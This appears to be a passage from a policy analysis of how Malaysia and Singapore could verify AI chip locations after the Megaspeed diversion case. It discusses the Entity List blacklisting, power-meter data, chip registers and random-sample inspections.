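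Malaysian meter readings might have helped the Singaporean police check whether the servers were running in the halls that Megaspeed named. If those halls had drawn almost no power for months after the servers supposedly arrived, few of the servers could have been running. But to show that a particular server had left Malaysia, the police would still have needed its serial number from the seller and a record of it outside Malaysia.

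### Malaysia's visits and its inquiry into re-exports

Malaysian officials also visited data centers where Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix rented space. On November 13, 2026, the trade ministry denied that these visits had cleared either company, according to *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed* (Tan, 2026). The ministry said the visits were part of its regular monitoring of the industry. It has not published what the officials counted, if they counted anything, so outsiders can learn little from the visits except that Speedmatrix had premises.

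In the same statement, the ministry explained its limited powers. A company needs no permit to bring AI chips into Malaysia, but since July 2025 it has needed one to export, re-export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, or to send them through the country in transit.

That date matters for the ministry's inquiry into re-exports because Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the weeks before May 15, 2025. Any chips that left Malaysia in May or June of that year did so before permits were required, although false customs declarations were already an offense and American rules still applied. The ministry therefore has to establish whether any missing chips left and, if so, when. A sudden fall in a hall's power load could suggest when chips that had been running were removed. Power data would not show chips that went straight from the airport to a warehouse and out again.

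On November 12 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, told reporters that he could not see which law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use in the data centers.

### The blacklisting and DayOne's decision

On November 23, 2026, BIS added seven companies to its Entity List, the American trade blacklist. They are Megaspeed, its Indonesian and Thai units, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, Speedmatrix, MSFusion in Malaysia and Swiftdata in Singapore. Suppliers now need a license to send these companies anything covered by the US export regulations, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined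 by the Treasury where appropriate, made the decision.

The listing affected much more than future chip sales. Tan reports that Malaysia's advice to data-center operators covers hosting, leases and services for all the listed companies. DayOne began contacting its lenders about Speedmatrix on November 24, one day after BIS filed the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). The Entity List mainly restricts supplies of goods, software and technology, and does not in itself forbid landlords from renting out floor space. But DayOne depends on bank loans and hopes to sell shares in the United States, so it had good commercial reasons to act before anyone forced it to.

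Evicting Speedmatrix could make the investigation harder. It rents 18 MW from DayOne, enough to run about 12,400 H100s, and for now investigators know where to look for its servers. Once it leaves, the servers may go to a warehouse, another operator or a buyer. Malaysian officials should record the serial numbers before late February 2027, when the 90 days that DayOne has set for ending the relationship run out.

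### Malaysia's proposed monitoring law

Johari announced on November 12, 2026, that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data-center operations and their use of high-performance chips. Companies planning data centers would have to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many AI chips they bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that they would also have to disclose electricity consumption. Johari said the government needed to ensure that chips under American restrictions were imported for domestic use and not for re-export.

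By early December the law was still a proposal, and the government does not appear to have put a bill before parliament. The proposal's scope had already narrowed. On November 24 Johari said that operators would not have to declare chips outside US export controls, as The Star's *Johari* (2026) reports. This exemption spares operators some paperwork, but it makes comparing declarations with electricity use less informative. Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s, ships out 3,000 and replaces them with exempt chips that draw the same 4.4 MW. The meter reading would stay the same, so an inspector who relied on it would miss the change.

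The government has not said publicly which agency would hold the information. The trade ministry is the most likely, since Johari heads it and it already issues the re-export permits. MIDA seems to have some tenant records, because the ministry used them to establish that Megaspeed's Indonesian unit rented no data-center space in Malaysia. TNB has the meter readings, and the Energy Commission already compares consumption with the demand operators declare, as Choy reported in 2025.

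Malaysia therefore already has much of the power side of the test without a new law, but it lacks a reliable record of the chips. Supply agreements require data centers to declare their demand year by year, and new projects need the federal task force's approval, according to w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers*. The charge for unused reserved power may not depend on the law either, because The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026) described it as a policy in mid-October, four weeks before the announcement.

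Whether the law will supply one depends on whom it covers. Johari spoke of companies planning data centers, but a colocation developer often doesn't know at that stage who its tenants will be or which chips they will install. Speedmatrix imported its own servers and put them in other companies' buildings. To catch a case like this, the law would have to apply to tenants, cover sites already running and require a new declaration whenever chips arrive or leave.

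On November 18, Johari said Malaysia's government was asking US authorities about the new license requirements and the rules on serving third parties, and would inform all 117 approved projects once it had official answers (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

Singapore, by contrast, plans to license any data center whose computing equipment uses at least 3 MW, according to Singapore Law Watch. The license sets energy-efficiency requirements and does not control chips. But 3 MW is enough for about 2,000 H100s, so the regulator would have a list of nearly every site that could matter much for export controls. Any later demand for chip records would have to start with that list.

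### Records that would make the evidence stronger

Regular disclosures would be most useful if they covered the same hall on the same date. Four kinds of record would fill most of the gaps investigators found in Johor.

| Record | What it would show | How a dishonest company could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Metered load for each site and tenant, at least monthly | Whether equipment is running, and since when | Run old servers or a cryptocurrency mine |
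| Tenants, their ultimate parents and the megawatts each one rents | Who controls the space | Rent through a front company |
| Chip inventory with model, serial number, owner and hall, updated at each move | How many chips there should be, and where | File false entries |
| Neoclouds' largest customers and the computing each one rents | Who uses the chips | Resell through an intermediary |

Together these records are harder to falsify than any one alone. By February 2026, for example, 68.4 MW at Bridge Data Centres had passed from Megaspeed to Zenlayer. The tenant list would have shown the change, and the meter would have shown whether the hall shut down in between. The inventory would have shown whether the servers stayed under a new owner, moved to another hall or disappeared from the records, which outsiders still don't know.

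Suppliers and operators will have to gather some of this information anyway. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the remote-access rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by companies from China and the other restricted countries. A Malaysian register could reuse their findings, but the American rule doesn't give Malaysia's authorities or the public a right to see them.

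### What an inspection adds

In research on verifying international AI agreements, Wasil and colleagues similarly separate methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data, from inspections, which need its consent. They also consider chips that report their own location or use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from others, which is a good reason to send inspectors inside.

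Inspectors don't need to check every chip. They can pick serial numbers at random from the supplier's invoices and ask to see those servers. The chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If a tenth of the servers are missing, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance. Nvidia's catalogue left about 37% of Megaspeed's imported chips unaccounted for. If those chips had been missing, a random sample of seven servers would have had a 96% chance of including a missing one. Estimating the missing share to within five percentage points takes about 400 checks.

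This only works if the inspectors choose the servers and can see them promptly at every site and warehouse. The list has to come from the supplier, because an operator that has diverted chips can leave them out of its own inventory. If the owner refuses to open a box, the inspectors have to treat its contents as unverified. Nvidia had this problem with Megaspeed in June 2025. Printed labels are easy to copy, so it is safer to switch on a few servers and read the numbers stored in the chips.

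Even a perfect chip count is accurate only for the day it is made, since the owner could move the chips a week later. A sharp fall in power load between visits would give inspectors a reason to return early. A count also doesn't show who is using the chips remotely. To find that out, investigators need the neocloud's customer accounts and job records, which are much more sensitive than a list of serial numbers.

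### Secrecy, sovereignty and cost

Operators have reason to keep some of this confidential. A rival could use a tenant list to poach customers, and the exact location of thousands of valuable chips would interest thieves and saboteurs. Governments can address most of these concerns by collecting the details privately and publishing only totals, such as metered load by district. DayOne's share prospectus gave its largest customer's share of revenue without naming the customer, which shows that partial disclosure can be informative. Confidential files do leak, as Megaspeed's did, so a regulator should ask only for what it will check.

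Sovereignty is the harder objection. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it prosecutes fraud and false declarations under its own laws. Malaysia might reasonably object to American officials counting servers in Johor, or to a register that changes whenever Washington revises its list of controlled chips. One answer is for Malaysian inspectors to count the servers and share only the discrepancies. They would be acting under Malaysian law, which already requires permits for re-exports.

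That arrangement would still involve some pressure, because the United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion. It would also work better if information flowed both ways. Singapore's police needed records from an American supplier and said they could not get them. A host government that is refused sales records will have trouble checking the chips and less reason to share what it finds.

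Cost seems the weakest of the three objections for large sites. Malaysia had 55 operating data centers in November 2026. Checking 29 servers a year at each would mean about 1,600 checks, which a small team could manage. By comparison, a single eight-chip H100 server costs about $244,000. Reporting could be a heavier burden for small operators, but a threshold of 3 MW, as in Singapore's licensing plan, would exempt many of them. That threshold would leave a gap, though, because the American rule applies to a Chinese customer with only about one megawatt of H100s. Companies also need time to adapt, which Digital Realty, an American operator, asked for during Singapore's consultation.
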